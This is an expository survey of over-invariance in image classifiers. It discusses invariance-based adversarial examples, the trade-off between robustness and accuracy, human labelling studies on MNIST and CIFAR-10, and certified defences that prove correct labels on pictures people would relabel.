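Jacobsen and colleagues also tested an artificial task, which was to classify points in 100 dimensions by whether they lie on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. Their network classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, yet they could move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's output. This can happen if, for example, a classifier computes a point's distance from the centre using only 99 of the 100 coordinates, and outputs "outer" when the result is above 5.5. One missing coordinate hardly matters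 for a random point, so the rule is practically never wrong on test data. But raising the missing coordinate of an inner point to about 10 puts the point on the outer sphere, and the classifier still outputs "inner". Jacobsen and colleagues confirmed that a classifier of this kind can reach perfect test accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which trained networks ignored up to 60% of the relevant dimensions.

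### Why ordinary training allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much knowing z reduces uncertainty about the label y. Write s for the logits and n for the nuisance variables. An invertible network loses nothing, so the information that the input x contains about the label splits into two parts:

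I(y; x) = I(y; s) + I(y; n | s)

The second term is the information about the label that the nuisance variables n add once the logits are known. Minimising cross-entropy raises the first term. Once the logits predict every training label with confidence, the loss can hardly fall further, even if n still contains many other clues to the label.

The MNIST network left much of the class information in its input unused. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% that the network achieved with its logits.

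To show the consequences, Jacobsen and colleagues made a version of MNIST called shiftMNIST. Each training picture has one extra pixel on its left border, and the pixel's position reveals the class. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training pictures, but it had learned to ignore the digit, so it got 73.8% of the test pictures wrong once the pixel was gone. In a second version, the background texture reveals the class during training but is random in testing, and the test error rose to 87.8%.

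Their proposed loss, independence cross-entropy, adds a second classifier to predict the label from the nuisance variables. The main network learns to classify correctly while making this second classifier fail, which forces the label information into the logits. They prove that, under three conditions, the logits then keep all the label information that survives a change in the data. The nuisance variables must contain no label information in the training data, the change must not add any to them, and the logits and nuisance variables together must not reveal more about the label than they do separately. The results below are error percentages for their invertible network.

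| | Cross-entropy | Independence cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST test pictures | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| MNIST test pictures, using only the nuisance variables | 0.34 | 27.70 |
| shiftMNIST, extra pixel removed | 57.09 | 34.73 |
| shiftMNIST, random textures | 73.71 | 59.99 |

With the new loss, swapping nuisance variables between digits changed the handwriting style but not the digit. However, the method only partly solves the problem. A classifier that uses only the nuisance variables is still right 72% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, so the first condition of the theorem doesn't hold. The loss also requires an invertible network.

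None of these networks was adversarially trained, and more recent work finds over-invariance in other normally trained networks. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) moves from one picture towards another in small steps perpendicular to the gradient, which leave the network's confidence almost unchanged. A normally trained ResNet-50 stayed highly confident throughout that the picture showed a goose, even when people would see a Scottish terrier.

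Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) measured the size of such regions in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random noise, they searched for pictures that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence. By their measure, these pictures varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Most of the pictures they found look like noise, so an oracle would mark them as garbage, and they don't show that the network confuses one real class with another.

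### Over-invariance within a radius

Jacobsen and colleagues put no limit on the size of the changes. To connect over-invariance with adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues added one. Let f be the classifier, O the oracle, ⊥ its garbage label and (x, y) an example that f classifies correctly. Take an altered input x* within distance ε of x:

- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
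- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x), O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The first definition leaves out the true label of x*, relying on the same assumption as the min-max objective. The second would be uninteresting without the limit on distance, because any 3 that the classifier mistakes for an 8 would count as an altered version of every correctly classified 8.

The label-change distance is the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label:

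ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is neither y nor ⊥ }

Take the two-pixel pictures again, labelled A if the left pixel is brighter and B if the right one is. For (0.6, 0.4), the ℓ∞ label-change distance is 0.1, because any larger change to both pixels can make the right one brighter. The picture (0.9, 0.1) is also an A, but it is 0.3 away. Some Bs are therefore much closer to the original than some As, and this creates a dilemma for anyone choosing the training radius:

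- At a radius of 0.05, training on this example doesn't constrain the answer for (0.9, 0.1). The classifier might call it a B, which would be a sensitivity error.
- At a radius of 0.12, the set contains (0.48, 0.52), which is a B. A classifier that meets the training objective on the whole set calls it an A, which is an invariance error.

A radius large enough to include (0.9, 0.1) would also include many more Bs. If the radius exceeds the label-change distance, a classifier that meets the objective must make an error. With a smaller radius, the classifier might still make errors, but it could also get every input right by learning the correct rule from its other training examples.

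### Would a better distance help?

The dilemma arises because the distance doesn't match the oracle's judgement. Tramèr and colleagues say a distance is aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't. Under such a distance, a radius could be large enough to include every label-preserving change without including any label-changing ones.

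Pixel distances on photographs are not aligned. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible. Keeping the classes apart doesn't guarantee alignment. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that a picture can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to some members of its own.

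Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. The proof shows how to get each from the other:

1. Suppose we have an aligned distance. Choose one correctly labelled example of each class, and give any new input the label of the nearest one. The example from the input's own class is always the nearest, so the answer is always right. Ten labelled digits would be enough to classify all digits perfectly.
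2. Suppose instead that we have a perfect classifier. Define the distance between two inputs as 0 if it gives them the same label and 1 otherwise. This distance is aligned.

So nobody can expect to find an aligned distance first and then use it to train a good classifier. But alignment is demanding, since it requires every possible 3 to be closer to every other 3 than to anything else. A perturbation set can be useful without covering a whole class if it contains only label-preserving changes and includes those an attacker is likely to make. The lemma doesn't rule out such sets.

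### Overly robust features

If training at too large a radius forces errors, one might expect test results to reveal them. Tramèr and colleagues built a small model to show why they may not. The true label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features matter:

- x₁ is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true label. The oracle uses only this feature.
- x₂ is +1 or −1, and it matches the true label with probability (1 + 1/k)/2.

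There are also many faint, noisy features, which we can leave aside. In the real world, k is large. With k = 100, x₂ matches the label only 50.5% of the time and is nearly useless. But dataset curators remove odd examples, which makes accidental regularities stronger. Tramèr and colleagues represent this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. For α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label in (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%, of examples.

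An input has x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 1 and true label +1, and an attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99. Lowering x₂ by 0.99 leaves it at 0.01, so a classifier that uses only x₂ still predicts +1. Lowering x₁ by 0.51 takes it to −0.01 and changes the true label to −1, but the same classifier still predicts +1. The table compares this classifier with one that uses only x₁. It leaves out the small share of labelling mistakes that the model also allows.

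| Feature used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.49 | Robust accuracy at 0.99 | Agreement with the oracle under the worst change up to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| x₂ | 95.5% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0% |

At a radius of 0.49, the x₁ classifier does better on the adversarial training objective. At 0.99 the x₂ classifier does better, because the objective treats the x₁ classifier's predictions as errors when they follow a change in the true label. The x₂ classifier is highly accurate on the test set but would do little better than guessing outside the dataset. Tramèr and colleagues call features like x₂ overly robust because they predict the labels in a dataset and survive large changes but don't determine the true label.

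### Why such classifiers still test well

A network can fit its training set at radius ε only if no two training images with different labels are within ε of each other. Curated datasets make this condition easy to meet. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits in nearly pure black and white, so even unlimited samples might not include the in-between shapes that an attacker can draw. The test set comes from the same source and leaves out the same shapes.

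For the network to also do well on the test set, the dataset must contain overly robust features. One candidate in MNIST is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5, which Tramèr and colleagues say is a fairly good predictor of the digit 8. Most pixels are close to 0 or 1, so changing each by up to 0.4 hardly affects the count. But the count doesn't determine the digit, since a 3 written with a thick pen also has many bright pixels.

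The missing in-between shapes also explain how the dilemma can exist even though Yang and colleagues found that the classes in benchmark datasets are well separated. They measured distances only between pictures in the datasets, and the distance from x to the nearest picture of another class is only an upper bound on ε*(x). The true value can be much smaller. On MNIST, the classes are at least 0.737 apart in ℓ∞, but people gave new labels to some digits after changes of at most 0.3.

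Data augmentation (training on altered copies of the data) can help if the designer knows which features are irrelevant. In the model with two features, randomising x₂ during training would force the classifier to use x₁. Tramèr and colleagues similarly added small rotations and shifts to the training attacks on MNIST. The resulting networks agreed with people more often on label-changing examples, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.

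### How fundamental is the trade-off?

Tramèr and colleagues use the phrase "fundamental tradeoffs" in their title, which is fair for the standard objective. Once the radius exceeds ε*(x), any classifier that meets the objective makes errors, even with more data or a better architecture. But the trade-off doesn't apply to a classifier that always agrees with the oracle, which makes neither kind of error at any radius. In the model with two features, the classifier that uses x₁ is an example.

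The cause is therefore the objective, and Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose changing it in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*. They count a change as adversarial only if it preserves the true label, which they take from a reference classifier such as human vision. They prove that if the reference classifier has the highest possible accuracy, then minimising ordinary error plus any multiple of this adversarial error yields a classifier that is equally accurate, so robustness does not reduce accuracy.

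A second theorem covers an objective that penalises every change in the classifier's answer within the radius ε, as ordinary adversarial training does. The same conclusion holds for this objective if the true label never changes within ε of any input that can occur. In Tramèr and colleagues' notation, ε must be below ε*(x) for practically every x. Suggala and colleagues show that without this condition, the objective can favour a less accurate classifier.

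Their new definition is hard to use for training. The search for the worst change would need the true label of every altered picture it considers, and a program that could supply those labels would already solve the classification task. This is the same obstacle as in the lemma about aligned distances. The definition gives training methods a goal, but in practice someone must still choose a set of altered pictures that probably keep their labels. Since ε*(x) differs between inputs, a single radius may be too large for some and needlessly small for others. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) therefore suggests adapting the robustness requirement to the margins in the data.

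*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) compares the two ways of counting errors, known as constant-in-the-ball risk and exact-in-the-ball risk. The first checks the classifier's answer against the original label, and the second checks it against the true label of the altered input. At a radius of 0.99, the x₁ classifier has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 100% and an exact-in-the-ball risk of zero. Robustness and accuracy may therefore conflict under one measure but not the other.

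*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) also attributes the conflict to the definition, but for a different reason. It argues that the usual objective requires the probabilities of all labels to stay constant throughout the set, when only the most likely label needs to stay the same. According to the paper, a trade-off can remain in practice when training data are limited.

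A classifier can also become less sensitive without becoming more invariant. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with linear functions in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*. A function that multiplies one feature by 10 and another by 0.1 overreacts to the first and almost ignores the second, so it can make both kinds of error. Reducing the 10 to 1 makes the function less sensitive but no more invariant to the second feature. By contrast, a classifier that gives every input the same label is completely insensitive and completely invariant. They conclude that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance all need to be measured.

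Experiments without a distance limit suggest that adversarial training reduces some kinds of over-invariance. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks that Salvatore and colleagues tested, confident regions had about 250 effective dimensions, compared with 3,060 for the ordinary network and about 10 for real photographs.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, adjusted noise until a network's activations at a chosen layer matched those for a real picture. They asked people to sort the resulting pictures into 16 categories. For the late layers of ordinary networks, people did little better than chance. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that such pictures remain unrecognisable in a wider range of networks. Adversarial training made the pictures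 significantly easier to recognise, though never as easy as real pictures, while training on random noise of the same size didn't have this effect. But among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between a network's robustness and how recognisable its pictures were.

These results don't contradict the dilemma, because they concern internal activations and changes of any size, whereas Tramèr and colleagues study the final label and changes within a radius. For example, an adversarially trained network may respond correctly when a picture of a dog replaces a picture of a goose, but keep its answer when a few added strokes turn a 3 into a 5.

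## Have over-invariant classifiers been shown to fail on handwritten digits?

On MNIST, classifiers trained to resist attacks often keep their answer when a small change turns one digit into another, and in the main study they did so more often than an ordinary network. The first evidence came from a 2019 workshop paper by Jacobsen and colleagues, which begins with a deliberately crude classifier that rounds every pixel to black or white before a network sees the picture. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so rounding reduces accuracy only slightly and undoes most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can turn a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes in a grey just below 0.5. People see a 4, but the network receives the same picture as before because rounding erases the new strokes.

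The workshop paper also tested real defences and asked people to label the altered digits. The same five researchers extended that study in a 2020 paper (Tramèr et al.), which is the source of the figures below unless stated otherwise.

### How the attack works

The attack looks for a small change that turns a test picture into a different digit. It never consults a classifier, so every network faces the same pictures. For ℓ0, where the aim is to change few pixels, it works as follows:

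1. Take the training pictures of all other digits and make many altered copies of them, rotated by up to 20°, shifted by up to 6 of the 28 pixels, slanted or resized. These alterations should leave the digit readable.
2. Find the copy that differs from the test picture in the fewest pixels.
3. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group them into clusters.
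4. Apply every combination of clusters to the test picture. Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. Use a generative network trained on digits to choose the candidate that looks most like a real example of its class.

In one case the test picture is an 8 and the nearest copy is a 3. Changing just one of the three clusters is enough to produce a 3. Removing unnecessary changes halves the number of altered pixels on average. The successful pictures differ from the originals in a median of 25 pixels out of 784, or about 3%.

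An earlier experiment shows how much the choice of pixels matters. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) showed 349 people original and altered MNIST digits. They could still read the great majority, even though the attack was allowed to change up to 112 pixels (14.29%) in each image.

The ℓ∞ version is simpler. It uses a target digit chosen in advance, such as a 7 or a 4 for every 1, and moves each pixel as far towards the target image as the radius allows. One of the researchers also altered 50 test digits by hand, using an image editor that kept the changes within that radius.

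### What people saw

Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unmodified. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. Everyone gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unmodified digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Allowed change | New label, automated attack | New label, handmade |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 55% | not reported |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
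| ℓ∞, radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

With perturbations of up to 0.4, the automated attack misses most of the digits that a person can change, so its success rate is a poor measure of how many digits are safe. At 0.3, a person could change only about a quarter of the digits. The label-change distance may therefore lie between 0.3 and 0.4 for many digits.

The ℓ0 figure is less certain than it looks. Tramèr and colleagues count 55 pictures with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus, which adds up to 107, although there were only 100 pictures. The text of the workshop paper gives 48, 34 and 18, but the table in that paper lists 55%. For ℓ∞ at 0.3, the same paper gives 14 successes in the text and 21% in the table. The lower numbers may be the pictures that met the 70% threshold, and the higher ones those whose most common label was new.

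### Agreement between networks and people

The researchers then ran six classifiers on the successful pictures, those whose most common human label had changed. One was an undefended ResNet-18. Two, ABS and Binary-ABS, came from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018). ABS has a separate generative model for each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the picture. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding the pixels. The fourth, ℓ0-Sparse, uses a Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. The last two were trained with PGD, one within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 and the other within an ℓ2 radius of 2.

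All six agreed with people on 99% of unmodified digits. The table gives their agreement on the successful attacks.

| Classifier | ℓ0 | ℓ∞, radius 0.3 | ℓ∞, radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ℓ0-Sparse | 38% | 19%* | 27%* |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ | 56%* | 0% | 16%* |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 27%* | 5%* | 19%* |

An asterisk marks changes outside the classifier's threat model. The ℓ∞ network, for example, was trained for changes of up to 0.3, so its mistakes at 0.4 show how it behaves but don't contradict any claim its designers made.

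Every defended classifier agrees with people less often than the undefended one in every column. The defended classifiers look much better on the usual measure, robust accuracy. The ℓ∞ network has a robust accuracy of 92% against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it gave the new label to none of the successful pictures at that radius. Binary-ABS has a robust accuracy of 60% at 0.4, but it agrees with people on only 8% of the successful pictures.

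The undefended network also does badly, especially at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues explain that a smaller successful change is less likely than a larger one to alter any network's answer. Some of the errors may not be over-invariance, because an answer counts as wrong in the table whenever it differs from the new label, even if the network has switched to a third digit.

The comparison also depends on which undefended network is used as the baseline. In the workshop paper, the baseline agreed with people on 54% of the ℓ0 pictures and none of the ℓ∞ pictures. ABS and the ℓ∞ network had the same ℓ0 scores as in the table, so both scored slightly above that baseline. Only ℓ0-Sparse and the ℓ2 network score well below both the workshop paper's baseline and the table's on ℓ0. The samples are also small. The column for ℓ∞ at 0.3 is based on about 21 pictures, so one picture changes a score by nearly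 five percentage points.

### The effect of the training radius

Networks that differ only in their training radius can be compared without choosing a baseline. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with PGD at ℓ∞ radii from 0 to 0.4, all with the architecture that Mądry and colleagues had used. The larger the radius, the less often a network agreed with people on the label-changing pictures. In a second series, trained on ℓ1 balls and tested on the ℓ0 pictures, agreement also fell as the radius grew, even though raising the radius from 5 to 15 increased robust accuracy against ordinary 25-pixel attacks from 41% to 65%.

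Over-invariance also extends beyond the training radius, even though robustness does not. The network trained at 0.2 was only 6% accurate against ordinary attacks at 0.3, but it still did worse than an undefended network on label-changing pictures at 0.3 and above.

These two findings are compatible, because a network can be fragile in some directions but unresponsive in the direction of another digit. An ordinary attack succeeds if any change within the radius alters the network's answer, whereas a label-changing picture is changed specifically towards another digit.

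Choosing a small radius may not avoid the problem, because invariance errors became more common even at radii too small to make them unavoidable.

### A correct proof and a wrong answer

Certified defences are open to the same failure. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) introduces CROWN-IBP, a training method that produces classifiers with certificates. To check a digit, the method replaces each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then calculates lower and upper limits for every internal value, layer by layer. If the original label's score is certain to stay above all the others, no picture within the radius can change the answer. With its largest architecture, the method certified about 87% of MNIST test digits at a radius of 0.4, with a clean error of 2% to 3%.

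Tramèr and colleagues ran one of these pre-trained networks on all 100 automated pictures at 0.4, including those whose digit hadn't changed. It gave 96% of them their original label, and its labels matched people's on 63%. (They give the second figure as 60% in their introduction.) On the 50 handmade pictures, its labels matched people's only 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would.

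People gave new labels to 37% of the automated pictures and 88% of the handmade ones, so a classifier that never changed its answer would score 63% and 12%. The network's scores are the same, so they are low because it keeps its original answers, as its designers trained it to do.

The proof remains correct because it establishes only that the network gives the original test label everywhere within the radius for 87% of test digits, not that people would still see the same digit. If the handmade pictures are typical, a person can change the true label of 88% of digits within 0.4. At least 75% of digits would then have both a certificate and a label-changing picture inside the certified ball, and the network is provably wrong on each of those pictures. Certifying more digits at this radius would increase that share.

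A classifier could have perfect certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 0.3 and still be over-invariant, because a person can redraw about a quarter of the digits as different ones within that radius. The separation that Yang and colleagues measured is large enough that balls of radius 0.3 around images of different digits don't overlap, and *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a simple two-layer network can then reach 100% certified accuracy.

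### Adding rotations and shifts to training

Because MNIST's classes are far apart, ordinary adversarial training doesn't reveal when the radius is too large. Tramèr and colleagues tried to create conflicts between training examples by imitating their own attack. For each training digit, they drew ten random combinations of a small rotation and a small shift, ran 40 steps of PGD on each, and trained on the worst result. A conflict could arise because a shifted 3 may be close enough to some 8 for their perturbation balls to overlap.

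With the rotations and shifts, high robust accuracy became harder to reach as the radius grew, as expected. At radii of 0.25 and above, training converged only if the radius started at 0.2 and increased in steps. A designer can treat this difficulty as a sign that the radius may be too large. That sign was missing without the rotations and shifts, when a network trained at 0.4 reached 90% robust accuracy at that radius.

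On label-changing pictures at 0.4, the new networks agreed with people more often, but those trained at large radii stayed below the undefended network.

### Training on both kinds of example

A more direct remedy is to train on label-changing pictures with their new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues tried this on MNIST in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023). They argue that the attack algorithm doesn't label its pictures correctly, so they had ten people label 500 of them and used the most common answer for each.

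The objection matters to anyone who wants to produce training data automatically. Only about half the ℓ0 attempts succeeded, so a rule that always assigns the old label or always assigns the new one will often be wrong. The objection doesn't undermine the earlier human study, which also relied on people's labels and reported that many attacks failed.

The table compares their training methods. The last column gives agreement with people on 100 handmade pictures from the earlier study.

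| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD attack at 0.3 | Handmade label-changing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then 500 pictures with automatic labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then 500 pictures with automatic labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then 500 pictures with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
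| Adversarial, then 500 pictures with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both kinds of example at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

The first two rows show the same trade-off in a different team's networks. Adversarial training raises accuracy under PGD from 0% to 88.9% but lowers agreement on the handmade pictures by 22 points. Automatic labels make the results worse in both cases. Human labels improve the adversarially trained network's results on the handmade pictures, but the network loses much of its earlier robustness when it is trained on them in a separate, later stage.

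Training on both kinds gives the best compromise. Compared with adversarial training alone, it gains 13 points on the handmade pictures and loses 10 under PGD. Rauter and colleagues calculate that it has the highest combined accuracy when between 43% and 90% of attacks are label-changing. The advantage is slight near the lower end of that range. With an even mix, joint training scores 75.0% and adversarial training 73.4%, but each test used 100 pictures, too few to trust such a small difference.

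Joint training was also unstable. After 923 rounds the network scored 87% under PGD and 76% on the handmade pictures, both higher than its final scores. The researchers suggest stopping training early, but using the test results to decide when to stop would make the method look better than it is.

A two-page study from a few months earlier is harder to interpret. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, added a loss that pulls together a network's internal representations of matching pictures and pushes apart those of different classes. Accuracy on label-changing pictures rose from 85.67% to 87.80%. But their loss treats a label-changing picture as a match for its original, and they don't say which labels they counted as correct. If they scored against the old labels, the higher accuracy would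 mean the network had become more invariant. Their ordinary attacks also used a single gradient step, which is a weak test.

### How far the results reach

Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had trained networks to withstand large changes. Its nearly black-and-white pixels make large changes unusually easy to withstand. Schott and colleagues found that a network whose only defence was rounding the input pixels to black or white kept 64% accuracy under all their ℓ∞ attacks of size 0.3, compared with 88% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

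The radii are also very large, roughly ten times the customary one for CIFAR-10. A radius of 0.4 is close to the size at which an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The most striking figures, 88% of labels changed and 12% agreement, come from that radius. At the more usual radius of 0.3, handmade changes succeeded on only 26% of digits, and one person made all of the changes. The rate probably also depends on which digits are in the sample, since Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of classes much easier to attack than others.

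The definition applies beyond images. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) defines the same failure for graph classifiers and calls it over-robustness.

A different test on digits ranks the defended networks higher. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, started from random noise and adjusted it until two networks confidently classified it as different digits. Thirty people then rated 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary test digits for the presence of each digit. ABS predicted the ratings best, and the ℓ2 adversarially trained network was in the next group, ahead of the ordinary networks. These pictures have no original to measure a distance from, and people see no digit in many of them, so a network scores better if it doesn't detect digits in noise. A network can do well on this test and still miss a 25-pixel change that turns an 8 into a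 3.

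## Do robust classifiers of photographs show the same failure?

The usual perturbation radius for photographs is much smaller than the radii in the digit experiments, but attacks within it can still turn some pictures into pictures of another class. It is less clear that adversarial training makes photograph classifiers over-invariant. One robust network stays confident in the wrong answer over a larger region than its ordinary counterpart does, but another does so over a smaller region than its counterpart. Several experiments also suggest that robust networks respond more than ordinary ones to what people see.

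### Label-changing pictures within 8/255

Bartoldson and colleagues tested the standard CIFAR-10 perturbation set, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, by showing attacked pictures to people. They first trained the most robust network for this task at the time, using 300 million synthetic pictures. It classified 93.68% of the clean test pictures correctly and 73.71% under AutoAttack, which leaves 2,629 errors among 10,000 pictures. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those 2,629 pictures and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people later labelled the clean versions too.

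A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave its original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, or about 280, most labellers saw the same new class as the network. In the others, the original object was no longer clear. An oracle would give the first group a new label and might mark many of the rest as garbage. Addepalli and colleagues had noticed pictures that partly changed class at 16/255, and this study found complete changes at half that radius.

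On average, the three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. If they and GPT-4 would also have recognised all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46% for the people and 85.31% for GPT-4.

The attack explains only part of the shortfall. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the clean versions, which implies that they misread more than a tenth of these pictures even without an attack. Those errors would explain about a third of the 9.5-point shortfall. The labellers were also a small group from the research team, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that some pictures change class.

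These pictures show that the perturbation set is poorly chosen, but not that the network is over-invariant. An over-invariant network would keep its originally correct answer after the true label changed. This network misclassified 632 of the pictures before any attack, and the attack changed its answer on the other 1,997. On the about 280 pictures with a clear new class, the network agreed with people, but robust accuracy counted its answers as errors.

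Any over-invariant answers within the radius would be among the 7,371 pictures on which the network kept the correct original label. AutoAttack can't find them, because it searches for changes that alter the network's answer. Finding them would require changing pictures toward another class without using the network, as Tramèr and colleagues did with digits.

Training attacks can also produce misleading pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues show a picture of a horse that could be either a horse or a dog after the ten-step PGD attack they used in training. The training procedure still labels it "horse", which rewards the network for ignoring the dog-like features. They give this only as a preliminary example and don't estimate how many training pictures change this way.

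*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a similar result on CIFAR-100, for attacks within 8/255 on a classifier that combines several resolutions of each picture. The successful attacks "not infrequently" changed what people saw in the same way as they changed the classifier's answer, but the note gives no count.

### A ceiling near 90%

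If some pictures in the set no longer show their original class, a classifier that agrees with people can't reach 100% robust accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues found signs of a similar ceiling by training networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitting a formula to the loss under attack. For synthetic pictures as good as real ones, the formula is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

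where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. As both grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches 0.48. A second fit converts loss into accuracy under a PGD attack:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L

A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Reaching that accuracy by scale alone would be impractical. They estimate it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

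The agreement with the human figure of 90.46% is suggestive, but both numbers are uncertain. An alternative formula in the same study has a minimum loss of 0.52, which converts to about 87% by the same method. The ceiling could also come from perturbations that change a picture's correct label, from ambiguous photographs, or from a weakness shared by all the networks in the fit, and the fit can't distinguish between these causes.

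Progress has been slow since then. In April 2026, RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, still ranked the network with 73.71% first. *VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse first, a modified version of the same network that scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduces that score to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing the invalid pictures from the benchmark. On the remaining 9,273 pictures, their network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%. Without a correction like this, a network could beat people on the benchmark by keeping the original label on pictures that no longer show the original object.

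### Searching far beyond the radius

Evidence from much larger distances comes from the search with which Balasubramanian and colleagues moved from a source picture of a goose to a near-copy of a target picture, a Scottish terrier, while an ordinary network kept answering "goose". They call the algorithm level set traversal, because a level set is the set of all inputs that receive the same confidence. Each round goes as follows:

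1. Subtract the current picture from the target picture, value by value. The result is the direction that leads straight to the target.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for "goose". Moving along it lowers the network's confidence fastest.
3. Remove from the direction in step 1 whatever part lies along the gradient. A small move in the remaining direction hardly affects the confidence.
4. Move 1% of the way in that direction. Then nudge each value by at most 0.002 against the gradient, to recover any confidence lost.
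5. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source picture. Otherwise go back to step 1, for up to 400 rounds.

The two-pixel classifier, which subtracts the right pixel from the left, shows what step 3 does. Let the source be (0.6, 0.4), with a score of 0.2, and the target (0.3, 0.5), with a score of −0.2. The straight direction to the target is (−0.3, +0.1), and its component along the gradient is (−0.2, +0.2). Removing that component leaves (−0.1, −0.1), which leads to (0.5, 0.3), where the score is still 0.2. The search cannot get closer to the target without lowering the score.

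With two pixels, the search stops well short of the target, but a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values, so removing one direction in each round leaves 150,527 others. For a linear score, the remaining distance to the target equals the difference in score divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights. This distance is smallest for classifiers that react strongly to small changes, so the search should get closer to the target on an ordinary network than on a robust one.

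Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the algorithm on about 1,000 ImageNet pictures with five targets each. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, which processes a picture as a sequence of patches. The adversarially trained versions used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255. The table gives the average difference between the final picture and the target. SSIM measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical pictures. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two pictures look, based on a neural network's internal activations, and equals 0 for identical pictures.

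| Network | Root-mean-square pixel difference | Largest pixel difference (ℓ∞) | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.915 | 0.057 |
| DeiT-S, ordinary | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.973 | 0.024 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial training | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.898 | 0.219 |

The robust ResNet-50 fails in the same way as the ordinary one: it still assigns the label "goose" to a picture that looks almost exactly like the terrier. The robust DeiT-S does better because its final pictures keep visible traces of the source, though they still look much more like the target.

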